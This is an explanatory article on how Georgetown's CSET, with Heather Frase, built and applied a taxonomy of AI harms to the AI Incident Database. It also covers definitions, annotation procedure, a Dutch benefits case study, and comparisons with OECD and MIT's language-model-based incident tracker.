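# Heather Frase and CSET's Annotation of Harms in the AI Incident Database

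## The database, CSET's two rounds of annotation and Frase's part in them

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online collection of reported harms and near harms involving artificial intelligence. Its *About* page gives examples such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash and a facial recognition system that led to an innocent person's arrest. Between 2021 and 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, classified part of this collection through a process called annotation. Its annotators read the documents about an incident and filled in a fixed set of fields, such as the kind of harm, the economic sector and how independently the AI system was operating. CSET carried out two rounds of annotation, each with a different set of fields. Heather Frase, who led CSET's research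 on AI assessment, wrote the framework behind the second set with Mia Hoffmann.

### Who runs the database

The Partnership on AI, a coalition whose partners include large technology companies, opened the database to the public in November 2020. Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, led the launch. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) reports that tens of thousands of people in 157 countries had connected to the database by July 2021.

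The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that exists to advance the database, now runs it. The Digital Safety Research Institute at UL Research Institutes provides engineers and other support. In mid-2026 McGregor was executive director, Daniel Atherton was lead editor, and the Collaborative's three voting board members were Patrick Hall, Kristian Hammond and Frase. Atherton does much of the collecting. The database's leaderboard lists 902 new incidents under Atherton's name, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from the next named contributor, Khoa Lam.

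CSET's annotators were classifying a collection that their own institution had helped to set up. CSET describes its early work with the Partnership on AI as a collaboration to create the database, and UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* names CSET among the organizations in the Collaborative. Zachary Arnold of CSET contributed significantly to the criteria for admitting incidents. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy when the database opened its first taxonomy to users, later joined the Collaborative's emeritus board, an honorary body with no governing power.

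### How a report becomes part of an incident

In the database, a report is one document, such as a news article, court filing or academic paper. An incident is the database's single entry for an event, and it can include many reports. According to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), the database held more than 2,500 reports on more than 540 incidents in June 2023.

Anyone can submit a report. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then asks whether a specific event took place, whether an AI system was identifiably involved, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near harm, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have come about in much the same way without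 the AI. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. It usually does not qualify if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked.

If the report passes, the editor searches for an existing entry about the same event. Suppose a local paper describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. The editor would add the regulator's notice to the existing incident, and would do the same with reports of lawsuits, recalls or apologies. The editor creates a new incident only for a new event, writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, sets a date, and names the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties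 and the systems involved.

The editors record allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. They may group many harms into one incident or record similar events separately. A Dutch algorithm helped to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and all of them share a single entry, while crashes involving the same model of self-driving car may each have their own. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss both cases in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and find no simple way to decide what counts as one incident. Incident counts therefore depend partly on editorial decisions.

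Those decisions have also changed over the years. The AI Incident Database describes its admission criteria as adaptive, with rules added as new cases come in. Two years after the public launch, submissions that described a danger but no qualifying event had piled up in the review queue, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for them, "issues". For example, a paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack on a class of models is an issue until somebody carries out the attack. The 2026 guide is much more detailed than the rules in force while CSET was annotating, but it uses the core definition of an incident that Paeth and colleagues gave in 2024.

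### Why outside groups add taxonomies

The editors' own fields record who built a system and whom it allegedly harmed, but they do not classify the harms or the technical failures behind them. A taxonomy adds fields for this, with definitions and rules for filling them in. Paeth and colleagues argue that a collection of incidents helps prevent recurrences only to the extent that its metadata lets people search and analyze it.

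McGregor explained in 2021 that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently, with good grounds, so the database hosts several classifications and endorses none as the canonical truth. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now has three: CSET's, one called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) for identifying technical causes, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Contributors, not the database, are responsible for their taxonomies.

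The database's editors decide what counts as an incident, but CSET uses its own stricter definition to decide what counts as AI harm. An incident can therefore be in the database and have a full set of CSET annotations without being an AI harm by CSET's definition.

### The first round, 2021

CSET's taxonomy was the first the database hosted. McGregor announced it on July 8, 2021, crediting Arnold, Toner, himself, Alex Friedland, Alexandru Muscă and "a revolving group of Georgetown students" who filled in the fields. CSET also drew on the work for a primer on AI accidents.

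McGregor wrote that CSET had applied the taxonomy to every incident then in the database. Hoffmann and Frase later put the number of annotations at 100, and several fields on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page add up to exactly that. The database labels the first edition of the taxonomy CSETv0 and the second CSETv1. However, the introduction on the CSETv0 page describes the second edition, including its procedure of having two people independently annotate each incident. That procedure belongs to the later round, not to the students' work in 2021.

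### The second round, 2022 to 2024

CSET started a second round of annotation in June 2022 with a new taxonomy. Frase was then a senior fellow and led the AI Assessment line of research, where Hoffmann was a research fellow. In July 2023 they published the thinking behind the new round as the CSET AI Harm Framework.

Several groups were already collecting AI incidents when Hoffmann and Frase wrote. The two largest collections they discuss, the AIID and a repository called AIAAIC, both showed a steep rise in recent years, but their totals were far apart. Hoffmann and Frase thought this was probably because the two collections defined AI harm differently and gathered reports in different ways, which would make their findings hard to compare. To address this, they proposed a general framework that any organization can adapt. Under the framework, an AI harm needs an entity that experiences harm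 or a plausible risk of it, and a direct link to the behavior of an AI system, but the finer definitions are left open. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID is CSET's own adaptation, with those definitions filled in for this database.

Over about a year, CSET's annotators applied the framework to some 100 incidents, and the team refined its definitions as awkward cases turned up. In the brief, Hoffmann and Frase thank five annotators: Ankushi Mitra, Yu-Jie (Grace) Liao, Manda Xie, Reid Benjamin and Reut Medalion. Mina Narayanan helped start the development and annotation. Hoffmann and Frase call Toner and Arnold's earlier edition fundamental to the new framework, and say that neither framework nor taxonomy would exist without the continuous support of the Responsible AI Collaborative, particularly McGregor and Luna McNulty. CSET also talked to the standards agency NIST, the OECD, the research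 organization MITRE and the algorithm auditing firm ORCAA about how to describe and track AI harm, and used their terms where it could.

It is hard to tell how much of this work was Frase's own. Frase led the research line and co-wrote the framework, but the detailed annotation guide has five authors: Hoffmann, Narayanan, Mitra, Liao and Frase. The framework brief lists Hoffmann first, while *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites it with Frase first. It seems safest to call the framework joint work from a team that Frase led.

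By September 2024 Frase had new affiliations. The paper by Paeth and colleagues lists Frase, the fourth of its five authors, under the Responsible AI Collaborative and a firm called Veraitech, not CSET. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference the following April. The AI Incident Database now describes Frase as the head of Veraitech, a senior advisor on AI testing and evaluation at Virginia Tech's National Security Institute, and a member of the Collaborative's board. Frase has also kept working on incident reporting, and in 2025 proposed, with a coauthor named Dixon, standard components for a mandatory reporting form, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm and technical data about the system.

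### How much of the database CSET covered

Paeth and colleagues give the most exact figure: in September 2024, 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had classifications under CSET's second edition, compared with 188 under GMF. A year later, Hoffmann wrote of "more than 200" annotated incidents, which is consistent with that count.

CSET gives a higher figure in the public repository that documents the taxonomy. It says there that it developed the taxonomy and applied it to "nearly 300 incidents" between June 2022 and June 2024, and that annotation has since stopped. Neither the repository nor the two papers explain the difference. Later annotation cannot explain it, because the count of 214 was made after the work had ended. That count is the better figure for how many classified incidents users of the database could consult, because it is exact and covers what the database held.

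Meanwhile, the database had grown to more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. In September 2026, the newest entry on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697.

| Date | Incidents in the database | Annotated by CSET, second edition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | more than 540 | about 100 | Hoffmann and Frase |
| September 2024 | more than 750 | 214 | Paeth and colleagues |
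| October 2025 | more than 1,200 | more than 200 | Hoffmann |
| September 2026 | numbered up to 1697 | no newer count | AI Incident Database |

In this table, CSET's share was highest in September 2024, at a little over a quarter. Two years later, 214 incidents would be about one in eight. The last figure is approximate because it is based on an incident number, and editors sometimes merge duplicates and retire a number. Even if "nearly 300" is right, CSET's annotations now cover fewer than one incident in five, and they include nothing from the more than two years since June 2024.

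In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a workshop paper from July, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) examined the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies and found that none had in practice been applied across the full database. If McGregor's description of the first round was accurate, CSET's annotations did cover the full database in July 2021, when it held about 100 incidents.

The second round may never have aimed to cover the whole database. In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase presented the AIID taxonomy as an example of how to customize the framework, and they did not promise to annotate every incident. Paeth and colleagues, including Frase, later described the framework more as an illustration of what incident annotation can do than as a solution to the database's own annotation problems. They wrote this after the work had stopped, however, so it may have been a convenient way to describe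 it in hindsight.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) has since set out the Collaborative's preference for taxonomies that already cover the incidents they are meant for, and for contributors who will keep applying them to new incidents. CSET's taxonomy would do poorly on both counts if CSET submitted it today, but it is still on the database's list. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also took its original ten harm categories from CSET's taxonomy, and uses a language model to apply them to the database's reports.

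## What CSET counted as an AI harm

CSET's definition of AI harm requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behavior. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, CSET cautions that organizations with other definitions may judge the same incident differently.

### A direct link to the AI's behavior

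In 2017 a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018. The car's AI model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and was late to recognize the person in the road.

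Under Hoffmann and Frase's counterfactual test, the AI need not be the only cause of a harm, but the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Taken alone, this test might include the Delhi crash, since a train that sensed the wall and braked by itself would not have hit it. A further condition excludes the crash by requiring that the AI's own functioning be part of the chain of events that led to the harm, not just that AI be part of the system that caused it. Annotators therefore have to look at what the AI did. Without this condition, the category would have almost no limits, because a more capable machine could have prevented a great many accidents.

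An AI system does not have to malfunction to be directly linked to a harm. People can use a system to do harm on purpose or make mistakes in operating it, and a system that works as intended can still hurt the people it affects. Hoffmann and Frase count deepfake pornography as an AI harm even though the software does what its user wants. CSET gives two examples in an explainer for policymakers. A hiring tool that uses names to recommend applicants is directly linked to the harm if its results are discriminatory. If a child dials a random number on a phone that has an AI assistant and the call is expensive, the assistant is not directly linked to that harm.

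The instructions for annotators are less strict than the brief. The brief's glossary requires that the harm "would not have occurred" without the AI's behavior, whereas the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page requires only that it "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. Annotators can also answer "maybe" if the link is unclear. The weaker wording is probably more realistic for people working from news reports. Paeth and colleagues, including Frase, later conceded that it can be impossible to know whether a harm would have occurred without the AI's behavior.

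### What CSET counted as AI

The general framework does not define AI. Hoffmann and Frase note that governments often keep their definitions vague to avoid accidentally excluding a technology from regulation, while academic definitions tend to depend on technical details that public incident reports often lack. For the database, they defined AI as the capability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence, such as reasoning or producing coherent language. This definition covers machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excludes traditional automation and statistical, rule-based and theoretically derived algorithms.

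Hoffmann and Frase accept that a popular equation for estimating kidney function is directly linked to harm, but they do not count the case because the equation is a fixed formula, not an AI system. The equation included a multiplier for race, and a 2019 study in the Mass General Brigham health system showed that it underestimated the risk to African-American patients. Doctors had used it for decades, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of Black Americans.

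The formula's simplicity did not lessen the harm to patients, and anyone studying how software treats Black patients would want this case in the data. Hoffmann and Frase write that organizations interested in algorithmic harm in general may want to include rule-based and statistical systems. They were studying AI specifically, so they needed an explicit rule to separate it from older digital technology.

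The rule is easy to apply to the kidney equation, whose workings are known, but news reports rarely explain how a company's or an agency's software works. CSET told annotators to choose "maybe" when they could not tell an AI system from an automated or expert-rules system, so its data include uncertain cases as well as "yes" and "no" answers.

### Identifiable victims and characterizable groups

An entity can be a person, a group, a company, a product, a place, a government agency or the natural environment. The kind of harm determines how precisely annotators must be able to identify the entity.

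Tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, must affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity. Annotators do not need the victim's name, as long as it exists somewhere and someone could in principle find it. Hospital patients who received a wrong cancer diagnosis from a faulty AI tool would qualify. This test probably excludes few real cases, because injuries and financial losses always happen to someone.

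For intangible harm, such as discrimination, annotators need only be able to characterize the affected group. Its members may share a race, age or religion, or just an experience, such as visiting a certain park or using Twitter. Hoffmann and Frase chose this looser requirement because harmful content and discrimination often affect groups rather than specific entities.

CSET's example is AdSense, Google's system for placing ads, which showed ads for criminal-background checks at significantly higher rates on searches for Black-identifying names than for white-identifying names. Because the difference is in rates across many searches, it would be hard to pick out one person and show how the ads had harmed them, but it is easy to describe the affected group as people whose names suggest that they are African American. If CSET had required an identifiable victim here too, it would have excluded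 much of the discrimination it wanted to study.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Tangible harm is material. A third party can observe it as it happens, verify it afterwards and say with certainty whether it occurred. This category covers injuries and deaths, lost money, and damage to objects, infrastructure or nature. In 2019, for instance, fraudsters used a deepfake to take €220,000 from a British company.

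CSET's thresholds for harm are low. Scraped skin counts as an injury, failing to get money counts as a financial loss, and infrastructure counts as harmed if it becomes less effective. Annotators record how many people died or were injured, but the taxonomy has no general scale of severity. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread to the framework later.

Intangible harm is harm that people generally cannot observe directly, even if they can see its cause and consequences. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who watches a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried. The framework's suggested categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy. Organizations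 can add others, such as psychological or reputational harm.

Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but one incident can involve both kinds, and one kind can lead to the other. For example, psychological harm may lead to medical treatment that costs money.

Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. Their annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. During a match in October 2020, for example, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Separating the two kinds of harm lets researchers use the tangible harm data without settling such questions.

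### Harm events, near misses and harm issues

Many reports of AI incidents describe harm that nearly happened or could happen. Hoffmann and Frase wanted to keep these because they help developers and users to fix a weakness before it hurts anyone, while reports of actual harm show how well existing safeguards work. They explain the levels with a self-driving car that cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

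- The car runs the light and injures a pedestrian. This is a harm event.
- The car runs the light, and the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. This is a near miss, because only luck, randomness or an unusual intervention prevented the harm.
- The car runs the light at an empty intersection. Nobody was in imminent danger, but the same fault could plausibly cause harm later, so this is a harm issue.

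In the general framework, a near miss is one kind of harm issue, but the database taxonomy gives it its own level. The second case closely resembles a real incident from 2016, when an Uber in self-driving mode ran a red light and nearly hit another car.

Tangible harm is supposed to affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity, but in the third case nobody was in or near the intersection. Hoffmann and Frase still call it an AI harm issue, without saying who the entity is. Presumably it is whoever encounters the car next, but that person is much less identifiable than a misdiagnosed patient.

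A harm issue still needs a reasonable probability of harm. CSET's explainer for policymakers divides potential harm more finely, into probable, implied and speculative. Harm is probable if a deployed system puts clearly defined entities at risk. It is implied if there is supporting evidence but nobody can show that a system in use would cause it. The explainer's example is a 2020 study in which researchers trained an AI on common X-ray datasets and found that it underdiagnosed some groups of patients. The researchers did not test the products that hospitals were using. An AI that accidentally launches American nuclear weapons is a speculative harm, because the United States has no such system. The explainer treats all three as AI harms worth planning for, but speculative harms would fail the framework's test because they involve no existing AI system and no entity exposed to one.

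The second edition does not separate events from issues for intangible harm. After reviewing many incidents, Hoffmann and Frase decided that the line was inherently less clear for such harm and that the reports often lacked the detail needed to draw it. Paeth and colleagues also say it is hard to know whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only had some chance of occurring. The annotation form has a single question about intangible "harm or risk of harm," so a discriminatory system that has already turned people away can get the same answer as one that only might do so. CSET's figures for intangible harm can therefore include cases in which no harm occurred.

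### Why the second edition records only three intangible harms

The taxonomy records three "special interest" intangible harms. The first is detrimental content, such as misinformation, hate speech, deepfakes, threats, scam emails and material that promotes self-harm. The second is differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability. The third is a violation of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. Differential treatment can also violate civil rights, but CSET gave it a separate category because its researchers were especially interested in algorithmic bias. Annotators were to record differential treatment only if there was clear evidence of it, not because they expected it from that kind of system.

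Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that privacy violations, psychological harm and many other intangible harms also matter. They give three reasons for their selection: the selected harms came up relatively often in the database, people working on AI and policy were particularly interested in them, and annotators could judge them with sufficient certainty.

Only the last of these reasons is about consistency, and it is stronger for psychological harm than for privacy. An annotator cannot tell from a news story how distressed a referee was, but can often establish that a system exposed someone's phone number. That seems no harder than deciding whether a post is misinformation. The case for excluding privacy seems to depend mainly on what was common in the database and what interested researchers at the time.

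Annotators can record some incidents involving excluded harms under other categories. Hoffmann and Frase describe the harm of deepfake pornography as reputational and psychological. The taxonomy has no category for either, but an annotator can still record the incident because deepfakes are on the list of detrimental content. One of their examples of a characterizable group is people whose pictures researchers extracted from image generators. They call this a potential violation of data protection and privacy rights, so an annotator might record it as a rights violation. The incidents may therefore stay in the data, but nobody can use these categories to count how many involved psychological harm or a loss of privacy.

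Detrimental content is also an odd category because, according to the field definitions on the AI Incident Database, such content is often not harmful in itself but can lead to injury, damage or loss. CSET recorded the presence of this content, which annotators can recognize in a report, rather than the harm it may do to the people who see it. That is a reasonable way to get consistent answers, but the count of detrimental content doesn't measure how many people it hurt.

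The form covers only three kinds of intangible harm, so when an annotator finds none of them, other kinds may still be present. Hoffmann and Frase said that future editions might add categories, but CSET stopped annotating in 2024.

MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the categories its tracker took from CSET. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, observe that CSET characterizes harm largely from a safety perspective. Their taxonomy also covers algorithms and automation, and has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. It should capture more of what people experience as harm, but annotators have many more category boundaries to learn and more chances to disagree.

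### How the database and the OECD define their terms

The AI Incident Database accepts events that CSET would not count as AI harms. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Their list of harms includes psychological harm, damage to reputation and political harm. They define an AI system more loosely than CSET does, as a technical or social arrangement in which AI capabilities play a meaningful role, and which may include rules, databases and human operators. Prediction is one of those capabilities, so the kidney equation arguably qualifies. The database has entries for both the equation and the Delhi metro crash. Its threshold may be higher than CSET's in one respect, because editors are supposed to leave out ordinary friction, such as a service outage that only annoys users, whereas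 CSET counts even a scrape as harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definitions a year after CSET. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Perset and Aranda thank Frase and McGregor for feedback.

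This definition is broader than CSET's. An indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and reputational damage, hate speech and misinformation count as harm to rights. The definition also covers harm that occurs before anyone uses the system, such as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Unlike CSET's definition, it does not require that the system can learn.

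Perset and Aranda at the OECD, however, wanted terms that many governments could share while each decided which incidents and hazards to cover. CSET needed definitions that two people could apply to the same news story with the same result, and the phrase "directly or indirectly" would have done little to help them agree.

The three organizations also use similar words for different things, as the red-light car shows:

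| Case | CSET | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car injures a pedestrian | harm event | incident | incident |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | near miss | incident, as a near harm | hazard |
| The intersection is empty | harm issue | probably an issue | hazard |

Near misses cause the most trouble because the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents and the OECD counts them as hazards. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept the OECD's definitions of both terms unchanged, although the database was one of the four resources they drew on. Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the dominant term and plan to harmonize the database's issues with it. Even then, the two collections would classify near misses differently unless the database stopped treating them as incidents or the OECD started to.

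## How incidents were annotated, first by people and later by language models

CSET's second edition splits the judgment about AI harm into small questions. Annotators described the setting of an incident, judged tangible and intangible harm separately, and recorded context such as the sector and the number of deaths. They could answer "maybe" to many questions if the reports did not settle them, and explain their answers in free-text notes.

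### The setting

The AI Incident Database lists eight questions about the setting, and CSET's charts page there gives reasons for most of them:

- Could the system affect physical objects, as a car or a robot can? If so, injury and damage are more likely.
- Did the incident occur in the entertainment industry? Physical damage is less likely there, and people have lower expectations of truthful information.
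- Was the incident about a study of data, not the AI itself? Flawed data do not always lead to harm, because developers may correct for the flaws.
- Had anyone deployed the system or sold it to users?
- Was it a test or demonstration? Four separate questions cover tests by developers or researchers and tests by users, each in controlled and in operational conditions. CSET expects more harm in operational conditions, and more when users run the test, because they may not know the system as well.

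Annotators then judged overall whether harm could be expected in such a setting. This judgment was only preliminary, since a system in a safe setting can still hurt someone.

The published definition for developers' tests in operational conditions mistakenly gives both "yes" and "no" as the answer for a test in controlled conditions. CSET probably copied part of the text from the previous question.

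### The two harm branches

For tangible harm, annotators first decided whether harm had occurred, had nearly occurred or could occur later. At this point they ignored whether AI had played any part and whether there was an identifiable victim. They then decided whether the incident involved an AI system, whether the system's behavior was directly linked to the outcome, and whether a specific, potentially identifiable entity had experienced the harm. From these answers they chose an AI tangible harm level, such as "harm event" or "near miss".

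Separate answers let a researcher see why an incident failed CSET's definition. The Delhi metro crash, for instance, would get a "yes" for damage and for AI but a "no" for the link between them. The kidney equation would get a "no" for AI. Someone who wanted to study all algorithms could ignore that answer and keep the rest.

For intangible harm, annotators recorded whether the incident involved detrimental content, differential treatment or a violation of rights, then again answered the questions about AI and its link to the harm. This time the victims only had to be a group that annotators could characterize. An incident could qualify as AI harm in both branches, one or neither.

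This part of the form also has questions about access to public services and about harm to minors. CSET asked about minors separately because US federal law protects people over 40 from age discrimination but does not treat minors as a protected class. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the answer about minors does not affect whether an incident counts as AI harm.

"Maybe" can mean that the reports lack a fact, or that the facts are clear but the case is borderline. Annotators who chose "unclear" for the final harm level, or left it blank, had to explain why in a note, so researchers need to read the notes as well as count the answers. The GMF taxonomy handles uncertainty more systematically. According to Paeth and colleagues, its annotators save passages from the reports, give their reasoning and mark each finding as known or potential.

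### Context

Annotators also recorded the date, the location, the sector, any critical infrastructure affected, and whether someone had designed the system to do harm. They chose one of three autonomy levels:

- Level 1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Level 2: the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can override it in real time.
- Level 3: the system provides information or a suggestion, and a person decides whether to act on it.

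The form has fields for the number of deaths and injuries, which can be above zero only for harm to physical health or safety. A lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. It has no separate field for the amount of money lost, although annotators could put it in the notes.

The technical fields were harder to fill in. CSET told annotators to enter "unclear" if they lacked the information to name an AI system's methods, which it expected to happen often. Annotators recorded the data inputs named in media reports, but could add another if it had probably contributed to the harm.

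### Checks before publication

Two CSET annotators independently classified each incident. The annotations then went through peer review, and CSET picked some at random for quality control before publication. CSET still warns readers that mistakes happen and invites them to report any they find.

The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators' fields, including *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so the same two people did not classify every incident. Independent answers expose ambiguities in the questions that a single annotator might resolve without noticing. Peer review can catch a misread article, but it cannot add facts missing from the reporting.

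### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Incident 101, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Only some of CSET's answers for this incident are available. Its note on the tangible harm level, in the AI Incident Database, mentions "financial harm and intangible harm" and a model described as a "self-learning black box algorithm". A test copy of the entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, has CSET's answers on the sector and the basis for differential treatment. The other answers in this table are illustrations.

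| Question | Answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system affect physical objects? | no | illustration |
| Was the system in use? | yes | illustration |
| Did tangible harm occur? | yes, financial loss | CSET's note |
| Was it an AI system? | yes, because it could learn | illustration, using CSET's note |
| Was there a direct link? | yes or maybe | illustration |
| Was there an identifiable victim? | yes, the accused families | illustration |
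| AI tangible harm level | harm event, if the link is a "yes" | illustration |
| Basis for differential treatment | nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status | CSET |
| Was there a characterizable group? | yes, families with a second nationality | illustration |
| Sector | public administration | CSET |

The link between the AI and the harm is the hardest of these to judge. DutchNews.nl (2024), in its account of a parliamentary inquiry, reported that parents had to repay all the benefits they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes. The algorithm helped direct suspicion at certain families, but strict rules turned small errors into large debts, and officials might have accused some of the same people without the algorithm. CSET does not require AI to be the only cause, so "yes" is defensible. "Maybe" is also defensible, because how many families would have escaped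 harm without the algorithm cannot be determined from news reports.

The evidence of differential treatment is unusually good because it comes from a regulator. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for what it called discriminatory practices, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Annotators could also record a violation of rights and a loss of access to public services. Paeth and colleagues mention that authorities took many children into foster care, so annotators would probably also answer "yes" to the question about minors.

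Dating the incident is much harder. CSET told annotators to enter the earliest date if there were several harms, to estimate the year if the sources allowed it, and otherwise to leave the field blank. DutchNews.nl says the benefits were stopped between 2004 and 2019. In the AI Incident Database entry, a Vice report says the false accusations began in 2013, while a Politico report describes a mother who was told in 2012 to repay benefits going back to 2008. The database dates the incident to September 1, 2018. Hoffmann and Frase say journalists discovered the system that year.

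Paeth and colleagues use this case to show how ambiguous an incident's timing can be. It is unclear when the tax authority introduced the algorithm, and the harm to families has no obvious end. An annotator looking for the earliest harm of any kind might enter 2004, while one looking for the earliest harm linked to AI might enter 2013. The form lets annotators mark a date as estimated, but that does not show how wide the range is. Choosing 2018 instead of 2004 would move the scandal by 14 years on a chart of incidents per year.

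The entry's reports also cover more than one system. Two of the six are about an algorithm that the consulting firm Accenture originally developed and the city of Rotterdam used to investigate people on welfare. An annotator working from the current entry would have to keep that system's data and methods out of the answers about childcare benefits.

### How much the annotators disagreed

Paeth and colleagues, including Frase, concluded in 2024 that CSET could reduce variation between annotators but not remove it. CSET had repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and had added the questions about setting to focus annotators on the essential details. These questions helped, but annotators still brought their own cultural and personal experiences to the same reports.

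Hoffmann and Frase cite a Scottish soccer club's camera that followed a referee's bald head as a case that invites disagreement. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 80*. CSET's published answer on special interest intangible harm is "no", but the database's editors list livestream viewers as the harmed party.

Annotators could all give that "no" even if they disagreed about whether the fans suffered, because emotional distress is not one of the three special interest harms. CSET made its data more consistent partly by leaving out a question on which people were likely to disagree.

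CSET does not appear to have published a statistic for how often its annotators agreed. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed more about death than about intangible harm, but they give no numbers. Without such numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much the questions about setting helped, or which fields are reliable enough for detailed analysis.

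### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Annotating an incident by hand takes at least two people. Simon Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes an automated alternative, in which a large language model reads and classifies the database's reports. Mylius built it while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it became the basis of the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, which has classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

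In the original design, the tool called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarized the reports, identified the harms and assigned categories of risk. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from a structured description that left out the original articles' commentary, which Mylius had found contributed to errors. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision and a rating of its confidence in the analysis.

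The severity scale now covers 13 types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* attributes the original ten to CSET's taxonomy. Five of these are tangible: injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or nature. The other five are intangible: toxic content, differential treatment, violations of people's rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. MIT added the remaining three, which include psychological harm.

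Each type has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it does not show that a small harm occurred. Mylius does not treat levels as equivalent across types, so a 4 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

### How well the model agrees with experts

In early spot-checks, Mylius found that around 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's on a scale of 0 to 10. Some differed by much more, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to a scale of 1 to 5 that June and reclassified every incident, so the early error rate does not apply to the current ratings.

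A year later, the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a more formal test for its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus on each rating. The team compared the ratings from eight language models with that consensus.

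The two reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two levels four times as much as a disagreement of one. The usual label for this score is "fair", two steps below "substantial". It covers 100 ratings, ten for each incident. Most incidents cause only a few types of harm, so many of these ratings were probably "negligible". In that case, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and kappa can be low even if two people usually choose the same level.

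Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 without any changes to their instructions. MIT's statement that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other is therefore accurate, but for severity that is a low standard. The comparison also favors the models, because the team compared each model with a consensus the reviewers reached after discussion, but each reviewer with another person's first attempt. A consensus is likely to contain fewer individual mistakes, which makes it easier to match.

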